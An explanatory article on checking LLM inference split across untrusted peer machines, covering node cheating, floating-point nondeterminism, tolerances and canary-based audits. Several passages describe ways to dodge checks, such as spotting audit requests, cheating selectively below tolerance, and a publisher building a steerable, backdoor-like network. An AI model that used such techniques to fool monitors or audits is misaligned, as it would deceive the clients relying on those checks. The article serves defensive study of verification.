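# Checking neural-network inference that runs on untrusted peer machines

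## How a model runs across strangers' machines, and how a node can cheat

A large language model produces text by passing arrays of numbers through a stack of layers, each of which needs only the output of the layer before it. Several computers can therefore split the model, each running a few consecutive layers and sending its output to the next. This is called pipeline parallelism. Companies use it inside data centres, between machines they own. Peer-to-peer networks use it between machines that belong to volunteers or paid strangers. This creates a risk that a data centre's owner doesn't face, because any machine in the chain can do less than its share of the work, or different work, and still send on an array of the right shape. The study of how to detect this is called verifiable inference, where "inference" means running a trained model rather than training it.

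### One request through five nodes

Large models are split across machines because they need so much memory. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, needs over 350 GB of accelerator memory, far more than a home graphics card has. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin et al., 2023) describes Petals, a system that runs such models on pooled volunteer hardware. Petals generated 0.83 tokens of BLOOM output per second on fourteen small servers across Europe and North America. A single machine that keeps the weights in ordinary memory and loads them onto its graphics card a few layers at a time could generate at most 0.18 tokens per second.

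A node is a machine, owned by a volunteer or other third party, that runs part of the model. The block of consecutive layers it hosts is called a stage. Suppose five nodes each host 14 of BLOOM's 70 layers. The client, the party that sends the request and wants to know that the nodes computed it as agreed, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of 14,336 numbers for each token in a table. In Petals, the client keeps this table and the one for turning vectors back into words on its own machine. Together, the two tables make up less than 3% of the model's weights.

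The client sends the vectors to the first node, which applies layers 1 to 14 and sends the resulting array, which has the same shape, to the second node. The second node applies layers 15 to 28, and so on through the remaining nodes. The array that a layer outputs is called an activation, and the one that a node sends to the next machine is a boundary activation. The fifth node returns its boundary activation to the client, which uses it to compute a probability for each of the roughly 250,000 tokens in BLOOM's vocabulary and draws the next token according to those probabilities.

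This first pass, in which the nodes process the whole prompt at once, is called prefill. For a 100-token prompt, each boundary activation has 100 × 14,336 entries, or about 2.9 MB at 16 bits per number. The next phase, decoding, produces the answer one token at a time. The client looks up the vector of the token it has just drawn, sends it through all five nodes, draws the next token, and repeats. Each boundary activation is now only 28 KiB, and Petals compresses it to half that. A 200-token answer takes about a thousand stage computations, one after another, so network delay slows decoding more than low bandwidth does. *Parallax* (2025) describes a later system of this kind, which has the same two phases and also passes activations between stages.

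During decoding, each layer uses two vectors for every earlier token, a key and a value. Nodes store these vectors instead of recomputing them. For a model the size of GPT-3, they take up 9.6 GB across all layers for a single 2,048-token sequence. A node's output at the fiftieth token therefore depends on everything it has received and stored since the request began, and one bad entry early on affects every later token.

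If a node disconnects, its cached keys and values are lost. Petals clients therefore keep a copy of every input they have sent to each stage, and send these to a replacement node to rebuild the cache. Borzunov and colleagues designed this for reliability, but it also gives the client a record of what each stage received, which several kinds of check need.

Petals is mostly inactive now. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source repositories, counted no commits to its code in the year before the index last synced. Other software still splits models across machines. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes software that puts layers 0 to 15 of a model on one machine and 16 to 31 on the next. According to the Mesh LLM documentation, a user can join a public network with one command, and the software splits a model only when no single machine can hold it and excludes machines with a round-trip delay above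 80 milliseconds from splits. A user who joins without a graphics card receives finished text rather than boundary activations, and so has less to check than a Petals client had. Other networks give each whole job to one machine. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) discusses a live example called BeeNet, and much of its reasoning about cheating also applies to split models.

### What counts as a correct computation

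A node's work on a request has integrity if every boundary activation it sends matches what its agreed layers give on the inputs it actually received. Write F for the function that the agreed layers compute, x₁, …, xₜ for the inputs that the node has received up to step t, and yₜ for what it sends on. Integrity then requires

|yₜ − F(x₁, …, xₜ)| ≤ τ at every step t,

where τ is the tolerance, the largest difference that a check accepts as rounding (honest machines do not produce bit-identical numbers). The whole history of inputs appears in F because of the cache. A request as a whole has integrity if all five nodes do and each node's input is the output of the node before it.

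Integrity is easy to confuse with confidentiality, availability and truth. A node can breach confidentiality while computing its layers faithfully. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attacker, the last of four participants running the 65-billion-parameter Llama model. It recorded the activations it received and reconstructed the prompt from them with 88.4% of the tokens right, yet it would pass any integrity check. Availability concerns whether an answer arrives at all and in time. The paper groups delays and altered activations together as "utility threats", but a client can notice a late reply without any special method, whereas an altered activation looks like any other array. Integrity also doesn't guarantee a true answer, because a model can be wrong even when every node runs it faithfully,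 and a tampered run may happen to give the right answer.

Whether a node has cheated depends on what it agreed to run. For example, a node can halve the memory its weights need by storing them at 8 bits instead of 16. Petals did this openly with BLOOM, and Borzunov and colleagues measured an average of 70.3% on three benchmarks, against 70.1% at 16 bits. The node is honest if the agreement allows 8 bits, but if the agreement specifies 16 and the node doesn't disclose the change, it has broken integrity, even though the client might never notice a difference in the text. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats a model's name as only a claim, and a provider's offer as a combination of model family, version, numerical precision, decoding settings and interface behaviour.

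Even a stated precision can fail to identify the exact weights. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a common format for models at reduced precision. None recorded the software environment that produced the file, which an outsider would need to rebuild it bit for bit from disclosed inputs. Using the published information from four repositories that did disclose their other inputs, they could not reproduce any of the files labelled "Q4_K_M", a popular 4-bit type. Two honest nodes can therefore both serve "the 4-bit version" with different weights. The agreement should include a hash of the exact weight file, as Lin and Zhang's protocol does.

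Hardware faults are a harder case because the node's owner has done nothing wrong. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) study processors that return wrong results without any hardware warning. Such errors caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions in the training of Llama 3. The researchers simulated permanent faults in a data-centre GPU and examined about 600 million corrupted values. Only about 1% were infinities or "not a number", the values that software commonly screens for. About half were zeros, and nearly all the rest were ordinary-looking wrong numbers. A node with such a fault still fails the definition, which seems right, since the client received a wrong computation. A failed check alone isn't enough to decide whether to ban the owner or ask for a new graphics card.

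Suppose the second node sends garbage and the third processes it faithfully. All of the third node's outputs will be far from those of an honest run, but it isn't cheating under the definition, which depends on the input each node received. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes how failures cascade in this way through a partitioned model during training over similar pipelines. A client that compares only the final activation with a trusted one can detect that something went wrong, but it needs to know the input to each stage to find out where.

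### Who might cheat

Unpaid volunteers gain little by cheating, but as Lin and Zhang point out, a paid worker who skips computation keeps the fee and saves the electricity. The nearest evidence from a paid market is in *Real Money, Fake Models*, for which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested resellers of access to well-known commercial models. Of 24 endpoints from three resellers, 45.83% failed a test of whether they ran the advertised model. A mismatch does not prove intent, and the figure does not give a rate for peer-to-peer pipelines because these services sell whole models. Still, it suggests that substitution is a practical worry wherever buyers cannot see which model is running.

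The simplest way to cheat is to be a lazy node, which skips some or all of its layers. These models are transformers, in which each layer adds its result to its input, so a node that forwards its input unchanged still sends an array of the right shape, with values of a plausible size. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also describes nodes that stop early and nodes that reuse old activations or make them up.

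A second kind of node runs the model but does less computation than it should. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists the common ways in which a provider with the full weights saves money: using a smaller or older model, lowering precision, pruning or skipping layers, shortening the context, changing a hidden configuration, and accepting tokens from a small draft model without verifying them with the large one. A node that runs only a single stage has fewer options. It cannot change the prompt, and it cannot simply swap in a small model, because the next stage could not use the activations. It can still lower precision, prune, or discard cached keys and values from earlier in the text.

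The saboteur wants a wrong answer and may use more computation than an honest node to get one. The fifth node has the most direct control over the output, since the client turns its activation straight into probabilities. The output table is public, so the node's operator can calculate an activation that makes almost any chosen token the most likely. Penalties that cancel the profit from saved electricity will not deter a saboteur, who isn't trying to save electricity.

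A node can also do any of these selectively. The tampering rate q is the fraction of requests on which a dishonest node deviates, and when q is low, random checks take longer to catch it. Qu and colleagues showed that activations reveal much of the prompt, so a saboteur could tamper only with requests about one company or one drug. The node could also try to recognise tests. Wu and colleagues describe a provider that sorts incoming requests, answers the likely audits faithfully and sends the rest to a cheaper model, so a public list of test questions would not catch it.

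Nodes may also collude. Borzunov and colleagues suggested that clients run a request through several disjoint chains of nodes and compare the outputs, but this fails if nodes in each chain agree on the same wrong array. One operator may control all of these nodes, since a new identity in these networks is usually just a new cryptographic key, and an operator can make as many as it likes. Nodes can also collude with the machines that do the checking, which Wang and colleagues include in their threat model.

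### Why encryption and signatures do not settle it

Mesh LLM identifies each node by a public key and encrypts the links between nodes, which stops outsiders from reading or altering activations in transit. Encryption doesn't protect against a dishonest node, because the node decrypts its input and can do anything with it before encrypting the output.

A digital signature on a boundary activation shows that the holder of a certain key sent those numbers, but the signature is still valid if the node skipped four layers before signing. Liu and Tsai make the same point about weight files: a publisher who has planted a backdoor can still sign the file, and only recomputing the file from its source reveals the difference. Petals' hash comparison has this limit too. Its nodes send each boundary activation to both the client and the next node, which can compare hashes to confirm that they received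 the same array, but not that the array is correct.

According to Lin and Zhang, signed receipts show whether both sides acknowledge a transaction, and an append-only public log exposes an operator who hides or rewrites records, but only an audit checks whether the worker computed as agreed. Signatures are still useful because a node that has signed its output cannot later deny having sent it.

### What a check should deliver

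The detection rate d is the probability that a check flags a tampered computation, and the false-alarm rate f is the probability that it flags an honest one. A value of d means little without the kind of tampering it applies to, since a check that always catches skipped layers may miss a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit precision.

False alarms add up across stages and can outnumber real detections. If f is 1% per stage and errors are independent, checking all five stages of an honest pipeline raises at least one alarm on nearly 5% of requests. If a node tampers with one request in a thousand and d is 90%, about eleven of every twelve alarms against it will be for requests it computed honestly. Anyone who wants to withhold pay after a single alarm needs a far lower f.

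A good check also provides attribution, meaning it identifies which node caused the fault. Without attribution, the client can only discard the whole chain, including the honest nodes. The check must use little compute, because a client that could rerun every request on a trusted machine wouldn't need the untrusted ones.

The known methods fall into a few families:

- A canary is an input whose correct activations the client already knows, sent as if it were an ordinary request.
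- Replay runs a real request again on a trusted or independent machine and compares the results.
- A fingerprint is a short summary of activations that survives rounding differences, so that a checker can compare it with a reference without moving the full arrays.
- A commitment is a short value, such as a hash, with which a node fixes its activations now, so that it can reveal them later but not change them.
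- A proof of execution is a cryptographic object showing that an output follows from committed weights and a given input, which a client can verify without rerunning the model.
- Attested hardware signs a statement of which program it ran, which shifts the client's trust from the node's owner to the maker of the chip.

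## Why honest machines give different numbers

Two machines with the same weights and the same input usually return slightly different activations. The simplest check, which would run a stage on a second machine and reject the node if any bit of the output differs, would therefore reject honest nodes too.

### Addition depends on order

Computers hold activations as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps eight binary digits, so between 1 and 2 it has only the multiples of 1/128, a spacing of about 0.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in this format:

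- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1.0: the first two numbers make 0.0043. The total, 1.0043, is nearer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the answer is 1.0078.
- (0.0016 + 1.0) + 0.0027: the first sum, 1.0016, rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 again.

In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same answer for these three numbers, but the order still matters for others, such as 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

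A single entry of a matrix product in BLOOM can be a sum of 14,336 terms. A GPU splits such a sum into pieces, adds up each piece in parallel and then combines the results. The split depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU, and on the kernel's settings. Both vary with the hardware. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) searched for the fastest settings on three types of Nvidia GPU and found the same settings for all three on only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Tensor cores, the units that do most of a GPU's matrix arithmetic, also round differently from one generation to the next, in ways that Nvidia doesn't document.

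Batch size can change the results even on a single GPU. A busy node processes several clients' requests together, and the number of requests affects how its kernels split each sum. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued that this is the main reason hosted models give varying answers to the same prompt. Repeating the same matrix product on one GPU gives identical bits every time, which is evidence against the common explanation that the unpredictable timing of parallel hardware causes the variation. Batch size varies with the load from other users, which a client can neither see nor control.

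How a request is split between prefill and decoding also affects the numbers. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a request with 100 tokens of prefill and 50 of decoding groups its cached keys differently from one that prefills all 150. This complicates checking, because the way to recompute a finished answer that takes the least compute is to prefill the whole text at once. For the same reason, an honest replacement node that rebuilds a lost cache from the client's saved inputs may get slightly different numbers.

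### How much honest runs differ

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times. The lab used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token instead of sampling at random. The runs gave 80 distinct outputs, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

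Yuan and colleagues tested twelve set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in BF16, accuracy on a set of 30 competition problems, each worth more than 3 percentage points, had a standard deviation of about 9 points across the set-ups, and answer length varied by about 9,000 tokens. In FP32 both figures fell to zero. Cooper and colleagues compared greedy answers from three GPU types. In BF16, the text differed between at least two of them on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark. Load alone has a smaller effect. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a server, its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems changed.

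Two machines can produce very different text even when their arithmetic differs only slightly. A rounding error changes the output only where the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, but after that the machines are continuing different texts. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in another run "have" was more likely by 0.01 percentage points. A fair comparison of activations therefore requires giving both machines the same tokens, which is easy in a Petals-like system because the client chooses them.

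Some differences that look like rounding have other causes. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for one Llama model inserts today's date, so runs before and after midnight had different inputs. For that reason alone, outputs diverged on up to 37.6% of prompts.

### Setting a tolerance

A checker needs a single number for how far apart two activations are. If a is the reference activation and b is the one that the node sent, the relative distance between them is

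r = ‖b − a‖ / ‖a‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If a = (3, 4) and b = (3, 4.02), the difference has length 0.02 and a has length 5, so r is 0.4%. Dividing by ‖a‖ makes the figure comparable between stages whose activations differ greatly in size.

Computing a single r for the whole array can hide a change concentrated in one token. Suppose a prefill activation covers 100 tokens whose vectors are equally long. If a node altered one token's vector by 4% and left the other 99 exact, r for the whole array would be only 0.4%. This matters a great deal if the altered vector belongs to the last token, which determines the first word of the answer. It is better to compute r for each token separately.

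To set the tolerance, the checker runs the same inputs on several machines it trusts, records the differences and places the limit just above them. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) did this for every operation in a model in *TAO*, a system for disputing a node's results. They ran 50 inputs on several GPU types, compared every pair of GPUs entry by entry, and summarised the differences by percentiles, because an average can hide a few large errors. They then took the largest value at each percentile and multiplied it by a safety factor of 3. The resulting limits raised no false alarms on 1,000 further inputs run honestly, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.3%.

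The tolerance also depends on which machines count as honest. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) scored each token by how strongly a trusted machine preferred its own choice to the node's. For one Qwen model, the 99th percentile of this score was at most 0.61 across honest GPU set-ups that used the vLLM serving software. It was 2.26 for an honest run with a different software library, and 0.52 for a node that had secretly stored its keys and values at 8 bits. A tolerance wide enough to accept the second library would also have accepted the 8-bit node, so the researchers left that library out of their main honest pool. A network can also exclude such libraries by listing the permitted software in its agreement with nodes.

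Calibration also goes out of date. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which describes a check on outsourced training, calls for new measurements whenever the GPU family or the trusted reference software changes. In a volunteer network, someone may join with a new type of GPU at any time.

### False alarms against missed tampering

Suppose that honest nodes have relative distances with a mean of 0.30% and a standard deviation of 0.05%, and that nodes secretly running at lower precision have a mean of 0.45% with the same spread. If both follow a bell curve, the choice of tolerance has these results:

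| Tolerance | False-alarm rate per stage (f) | Honest five-stage requests with an alarm | Detection rate (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | 16% | 58% | 98% |
| 0.40% | 2.3% | 11% | 84% |
| 0.45% | 0.13% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 0.50% | 0.003% | 0.02% | 16% |

No row in the table has error rates low enough to justify withholding pay after one check. Averaging four independent measurements halves the spread, so a tolerance of 0.375% on the mean gives a false-alarm rate of 0.13% and a detection rate of 99.87%. Karvonen and colleagues saw a similar improvement in practice when they compared compressed activations to detect an 8-bit cache. Their detector was barely better than guessing on one token and nearly perfect on sixteen.

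Averaging assumes that the errors are independent, but an honest node with an unusual GPU may be off in the same way every time. Averaging also works less well against a node that cheats only some of the time. If the node in this example cheats on only one of the four measurements, the expected mean falls to about 0.34% and the check detects the cheating only 7% of the time.

### Kernels that give identical bits

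If all honest machines added their numbers in the same order, the tolerance could be zero. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the other requests in the batch. These kernels made all 1,000 of the Feynman answers identical, but they were slower than the standard software. A job of 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. Matrix products alone lost about 20% of their speed.

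*LLM-42* (2026) reports a larger loss. Batch-invariant matrix products peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for the standard ones. When a single request needed determinism, its whole batch had to run on the slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56%.

More recent systems have recovered most of this speed. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, now have deterministic modes. Xin and colleagues found that these modes take 1.67 to 10.3 times the standard time per token. Their own system, Detent, keeps many of the fast kernels and fixes in advance only the settings that would otherwise change with the batch. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time when tuned for each load. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the shapes of the batches it passes to ordinary kernels, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference.

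A mode with "deterministic" in its name can still give varying results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang on one type of GPU. When SGLang's deterministic mode ran a Llama model with one attention kernel, decoding gave the same bits as a prefill of the same text at only 3 of 384 positions. That mismatch would defeat a checker that recomputes answers by prefill. On a small Gemma model, every deterministic set-up they tried failed some comparisons in all four tests. Their own engine passed all 5,488 comparisons, and they proved by computer that batching and caching cannot change its results, given some assumptions about the compiler and other trusted parts. It is still slower than the standard modes. They also note that a deterministic program can produce the same wrong numbers every time.

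These systems produce identical bits as long as the set-up, including the type of GPU, stays the same. A peer-to-peer network has many types of GPU, so it needs identical bits across all of them, which is harder to achieve. Cooper and colleagues aimed for this with kernels that avoid tensor cores and do the arithmetic in FP32 on the GPU's general-purpose units, where the IEEE 754 standard fixes the result of each operation to the last bit. The order of addition depends only on the shape of the matrices. In all seven test cases, the linear layers (the matrix products that make up most of a model's work) matched bit for bit on three generations of GPU. The method ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, an earlier FP32 method from Yuan and colleagues that made differences rarer but did not eliminate them.

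Attention results can still differ between GPU types, because Cooper and colleagues left attention to the standard kernels. The margin between the two leading tokens was identical at 98.4% of positions when they compared the A100 with the L40S, but at only 9.6% when they compared against the third GPU type, the H100. An exact comparison would therefore still reject most of what an honest H100 owner computes. Higher precision alone won't fix this. Cooper and colleagues found that cutting rounding error tenfold makes changed tokens about ten times rarer, but they found no point at which the changes stopped.

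### Error bounds for each operation

A checker can also narrow the tolerance by calculating how much rounding error a particular operation could produce. Under IEEE 754, one addition or multiplication has a relative error of at most u, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in FP32. Adding n numbers one after another takes k = n − 1 additions, and Yao and colleagues use the standard result that the computed sum ŝ then satisfies

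|ŝ − s| ≤ γ (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = ku / (1 − ku).

For 14,336 terms, γ is about 0.00085. This worst-case bound assumes that all the errors have the same sign. If they partly cancel, as they usually do, a second formula gives a bound of about 4u√k, or 0.000029 here. This smaller bound holds with at least 99.93% probability. Neither formula requires trial runs on other machines.

The bounds are still loose in practice. Yao and colleagues found that tolerances measured from honest runs were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones. The theory is also of little use for sums kept entirely in BF16, where u is about 0.004 and the first formula breaks down after 256 additions. It also assumes standard rounding, which tensor cores do not follow. According to Cooper and colleagues, modern Nvidia GPUs typically run even nominal FP32 matrix products on tensor cores unless someone turns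 this off. These bounds are most useful for settling a dispute about a single operation, because checking every operation requires the node to send far more data than its boundary activation.

### Whether a tolerated deviation can matter

Suppose the first of five nodes sends an activation that is off by 0.4%, about the largest error that rounding one number to BF16 can cause. If each of the four later nodes multiplies the relative error by 1.5, the final error is 0.4% × 1.5⁴ ≈ 2%, even though those four nodes are honest.

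This growth makes it easy to blame the wrong node. Suppose the client compares every boundary activation with a trusted run that began from the original prompt, and allows an error of 0.5% at each stage. The first node passes with an error of 0.4%, but that error grows to 0.6% in the second stage, so the second node fails even though it is honest. To avoid this, the client has to calculate each stage's reference from the input that the node received. Checking only the last activation also works poorly, because it requires a wide tolerance. If each of the five stages adds an independent error of 0.4% and the gain is again 1.5, the last activation is off by about 2.7% even when every node is honest. The tolerance must be at least that wide, so a dishonest fifth node can add an error nearly as large as the whole tolerance and still pass.

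The gain of 1.5 is only an illustration. In the three models that Yao and colleagues traced, differences between GPUs stayed at around 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ in FP32 and did not grow steadily from the first layer to the last. But a saboteur can look for the direction that later layers amplify most, whereas rounding errors point in no particular direction.

*A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) proves that checking every layer to within a tolerance doesn't, in general, protect the final output. The proof assumes a simple network of k layers in which every layer but the last replaces negative numbers with zero. All weights are at most g in absolute value, with g greater than 1, and all outputs lie between −B and B. The checker recomputes each layer from the activation the node supplied for the previous layer, and accepts if no entry is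 off by more than τ.

For any such network, Zamir constructs a slightly wider one of the same depth that computes exactly the same function. Whoever runs the new network can nevertheless steer it to any output between −B and B, on any input, and pass the check at every layer. The construction adds channels that hold zero throughout an honest run. A dishonest node puts a value no larger than τ into them at the first layer, which the check accepts as rounding. The k − 2 layers in the middle each multiply this value by g, and the last layer multiplies it by

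M = 2B / (τ gᵏ⁻²)

and adds it to the output. With 20 layers, g = 2, B = 20 and τ = 0.001, the middle layers multiply the value by 2¹⁸, or 262,144, and M is only about 0.15. None of these weights would look unusual.

The theorem concerns a network deliberately built to be steerable. A node cannot add such channels to a published model if the agreement includes a hash of the weights, so in a peer-to-peer network the threat would come from the model's publisher. Zamir considers this realistic because a publisher could build in the weakness without changing any result on ordinary tests. The theorem does not establish whether errors grow anywhere near as fast in some directions in an ordinary trained transformer, which also has attention and normalisation steps. Ruling this out for a given model would require extra assumptions about its stability or an analysis of how errors spread through it.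 *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes a later proof system, cites Zamir's result and leaves a similar question open about its own approximations.

Yao and colleagues searched for small changes that would switch a trained model's prediction while staying within the limit at every operation. With tolerances measured from honest runs, none of their attacks succeeded on any of three models, even with the tolerances made three times looser. With the worst-case bounds, up to 12.6% succeeded on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and up to 58.6% on BERT-large, an older and smaller model. These tests used FP32 and checked every operation, so they are weak evidence for the case where a client sees only 16-bit activations at the boundaries between stages. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spots of Detection*, found that deviations no larger than ordinary rounding can ruin an answer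 and cause an honest node to be blamed.

Exact comparison doesn't have this weakness because, as Zamir notes, only one sequence of activations can pass when τ is zero. A network that can get identical bits from all its nodes therefore gives up speed but avoids this weakness as well as lowering its false-alarm rate.

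## Canary inputs with known answers

Canaries are test inputs with known activations, disguised as ordinary requests. A node that cannot tell canaries from real requests has to treat both the same way, so its handling of the canaries is evidence of how it handles real requests.

### Preparing and sending canaries

The client first chooses some texts, each with a prompt and a continuation. A machine it trusts then runs the agreed weights on each text and saves the activations at every stage boundary as reference activations. The BLOOM example has five stages, so each canary has five arrays.

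The trusted machine doesn't need enough graphics memory for the whole model. It can load layers 1 to 14, run all the canaries through them, save the activations, then load layers 15 to 28 and continue from there. If 14 layers are too many, it can load one at a time. Loading layers this way is too slow for chat, but Borzunov and colleagues note that it works well for large numbers of short texts. A batch of 1,000 canaries needs each layer loaded only once. If each canary has 300 tokens, the arithmetic for the batch takes about 35 minutes on a GPU that sustains 50 trillion operations per second. The saved activations occupy about 43 MB per canary.

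A canary needs a continuation as well as a prompt, because otherwise a node could process prompts honestly and take shortcuts during decoding. The client sends the prompt, then feeds in the prepared continuation one token at a time as if it had just sampled each token, ignoring the probabilities it gets from the last node's activations. An activation in these models depends only on the current token and earlier ones, so one trusted pass over the whole text gives a reference for every decoding step, apart from rounding differences between prefill and decoding. The continuation can be an old answer from the untrusted network, because the trusted machine computes the reference activations itself.

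The client then mixes the canaries with real requests. The canary share c is the fraction of all requests that are canaries. With c = 2%, one request in fifty is a canary on average. The client should decide at random each time whether to send a canary, because a node could learn to expect one at every fiftieth request if the schedule were fixed. Wang and colleagues also assume an adversary who watches messages and timing to guess when a node is working on a check.

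For each token, the client computes the relative distance between the returned activations and the reference, and it records a failure if any distance exceeds the tolerance.

### Testing one stage or the whole pipeline

To test the second node alone, the client sends it the saved activation from the end of layer 14 and compares the reply with the reference for layer 28. Since the input is correct, a failure points to the second node or to a tolerance that is too tight. The tolerance needs to allow for rounding errors from only that node.

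Alternatively, the client can send the canary through all five nodes, as it would a real request. This tests every node and the links between them at once. It can also expose nodes that cheat only when a particular partner is in the chain, which testing a single node would miss.

Failures in a whole-pipeline test are harder to interpret. Suppose the first boundary activation matches its reference and the other four don't. The second node probably caused the mismatch, but an error within the first stage's tolerance may have grown in the second, so the trusted machine has to recompute the second stage from the array the first node sent. The client learns nothing about the last three nodes, because they worked from a bad input.

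Petals suits both kinds of test because its clients receive every boundary activation. In the basic version that Borzunov and colleagues describe, the client also forwards each activation to the next node, so a direct test of one stage arrives the same way as real work. In the faster version, nodes send activations directly to each other, so a node could recognize a test if the input came only from the client.

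### Earlier tests in volunteer computing

Tests with known answers are older than language models. Volunteer computing projects such as SETI@home, which searched radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life, also split work among strangers' computers. *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) covers the case where participants are paid and some claim credit for work they didn't do.

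Golle and Mironov proposed "ringers" to catch cheating in a search for the input that produces a given output of a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Each participant searches one part of the possible range. Only one part contains the answer, so most honest participants report that they found nothing, and a cheat can report the same without searching. To detect this, the organiser picks a few secret inputs from the participant's range, computes their outputs, and adds these to the list of outputs to look for. The participant cannot tell which outputs are ringers and has to search the whole range to be sure of finding them all. With ten ringers placed at random, someone who searches only half the range has about a one in a thousand chance of finding all ten.

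Ringers have two advantages over canaries. They take little computation to prepare, because the organiser computes the function once for each ringer while the participant has to search for it, whereas a canary takes the trusted machine about as much arithmetic as it takes the nodes. Ringers are also part of the task they check, so a participant who finds them all has probably done that task. Passing a canary is evidence about real requests only if the node treats them the same way, because the canary is a separate request.

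Luis Sarmenta, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied two more general methods in simulations run on Bayanihan, a volunteer computing system. In voting, several volunteers do the same task and the organiser accepts the majority's answer. In spot-checking, the organiser occasionally assigns a task whose answer it already knows. According to *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems*, voting reduces errors exponentially as the number of copies grows, but it at least doubles the work and works poorly when there are many saboteurs. Spot-checking adds only a fraction to the work, and the error rate falls in inverse proportion to the amount of work done.

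Later designs for peer-to-peer computing used quizzes, which are tasks with known answers hidden in a package of ordinary tasks. The client accepted or rejected the package based on the quiz answers. This was meant to combat collusion, since the client could detect a wrong quiz answer even if all the peers agreed on it.

Similar ideas appear in proposals for language models. Borzunov and colleagues suggest that some participants act as validators, testing nodes with requests that look like ordinary users' requests. Lin and Zhang require newcomers to pass known-answer tests before joining. They treat these tests only as evidence that a machine can do the work it offers, and rely on later audits and the threat of lost earnings to deter cheating.

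### How many canaries it takes to catch a node

Suppose a node tampers with a fraction q of its requests, without knowing which are canaries. A canary exposes the node if the node tampers with it and the check notices, which has probability qd. The node passes with probability 1 − qd, and it passes k independent canaries in a row with probability (1 − qd)ᵏ. The chance of catching it at least once is therefore

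1 − (1 − qd)ᵏ.

For this to reach 95%, k must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − qd), or roughly 3/(qd) when qd is small. If the check notices all tampering (d = 1), the numbers are:

| Tampering rate (q) | Canaries needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A node that always skips its layers fails the first canary, but one that cheats rarely can go undetected for a long time. A weaker check also needs more canaries, and with d = 84%, the number required for q = 1% rises from 299 to 356. Extra canaries help only if the check misses tampering by chance. If a node's 8-bit weights always shift its activations by less than the tolerance, d is zero for that kind of cheating, and the node will pass any number of canaries.

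The client also has to spread the canaries over time. Suppose a node cheats for one hour in every twenty, so that q is 5%. If the client sends 59 canaries at random times, it has a 95% chance of catching the node. If it sends all 59 within a few minutes, they will almost always all fall inside the dishonest hour or all fall outside it, so the chance is only about 5%.

One person may not send enough requests for canaries to work. Someone who makes 50 requests a day, 2% of them canaries, sends one canary a day and would need about ten months to send 299 through the same nodes. A thousand such users who pooled their results would need just over seven hours. Shared validators would have the same advantage, but users would have to trust them to report results honestly.

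### Why one failure isn't enough

Honest nodes sometimes fail canaries. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per canary, an honest node fails at least one of 299 canaries with probability 1 − 0.999²⁹⁹, or about 26%. In a chain of five honest nodes, each given 299 canaries, the chance that at least one node fails a canary is about 78%. A client that banned nodes after a single failure would soon ban many honest ones.

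The client can instead require several failures, but then it needs more canaries to keep the same chance of catching a dishonest node. The next table assumes a dishonest node with q = 1%, a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. For simplicity, the middle column leaves out false alarms on canaries that the dishonest node computes correctly.

| Failures required | Canaries needed for a 95% chance of detection | Chance of flagging an honest node |
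|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 26% |
| 2 | 473 | 8.2% |
| 3 | 628 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 913 | 0.25% |

Requiring five failures instead of one takes about three times as many canaries but makes wrongful flags about a hundred times rarer. If the client required three failures but still sent 299 canaries, it would catch the dishonest node 58% of the time.

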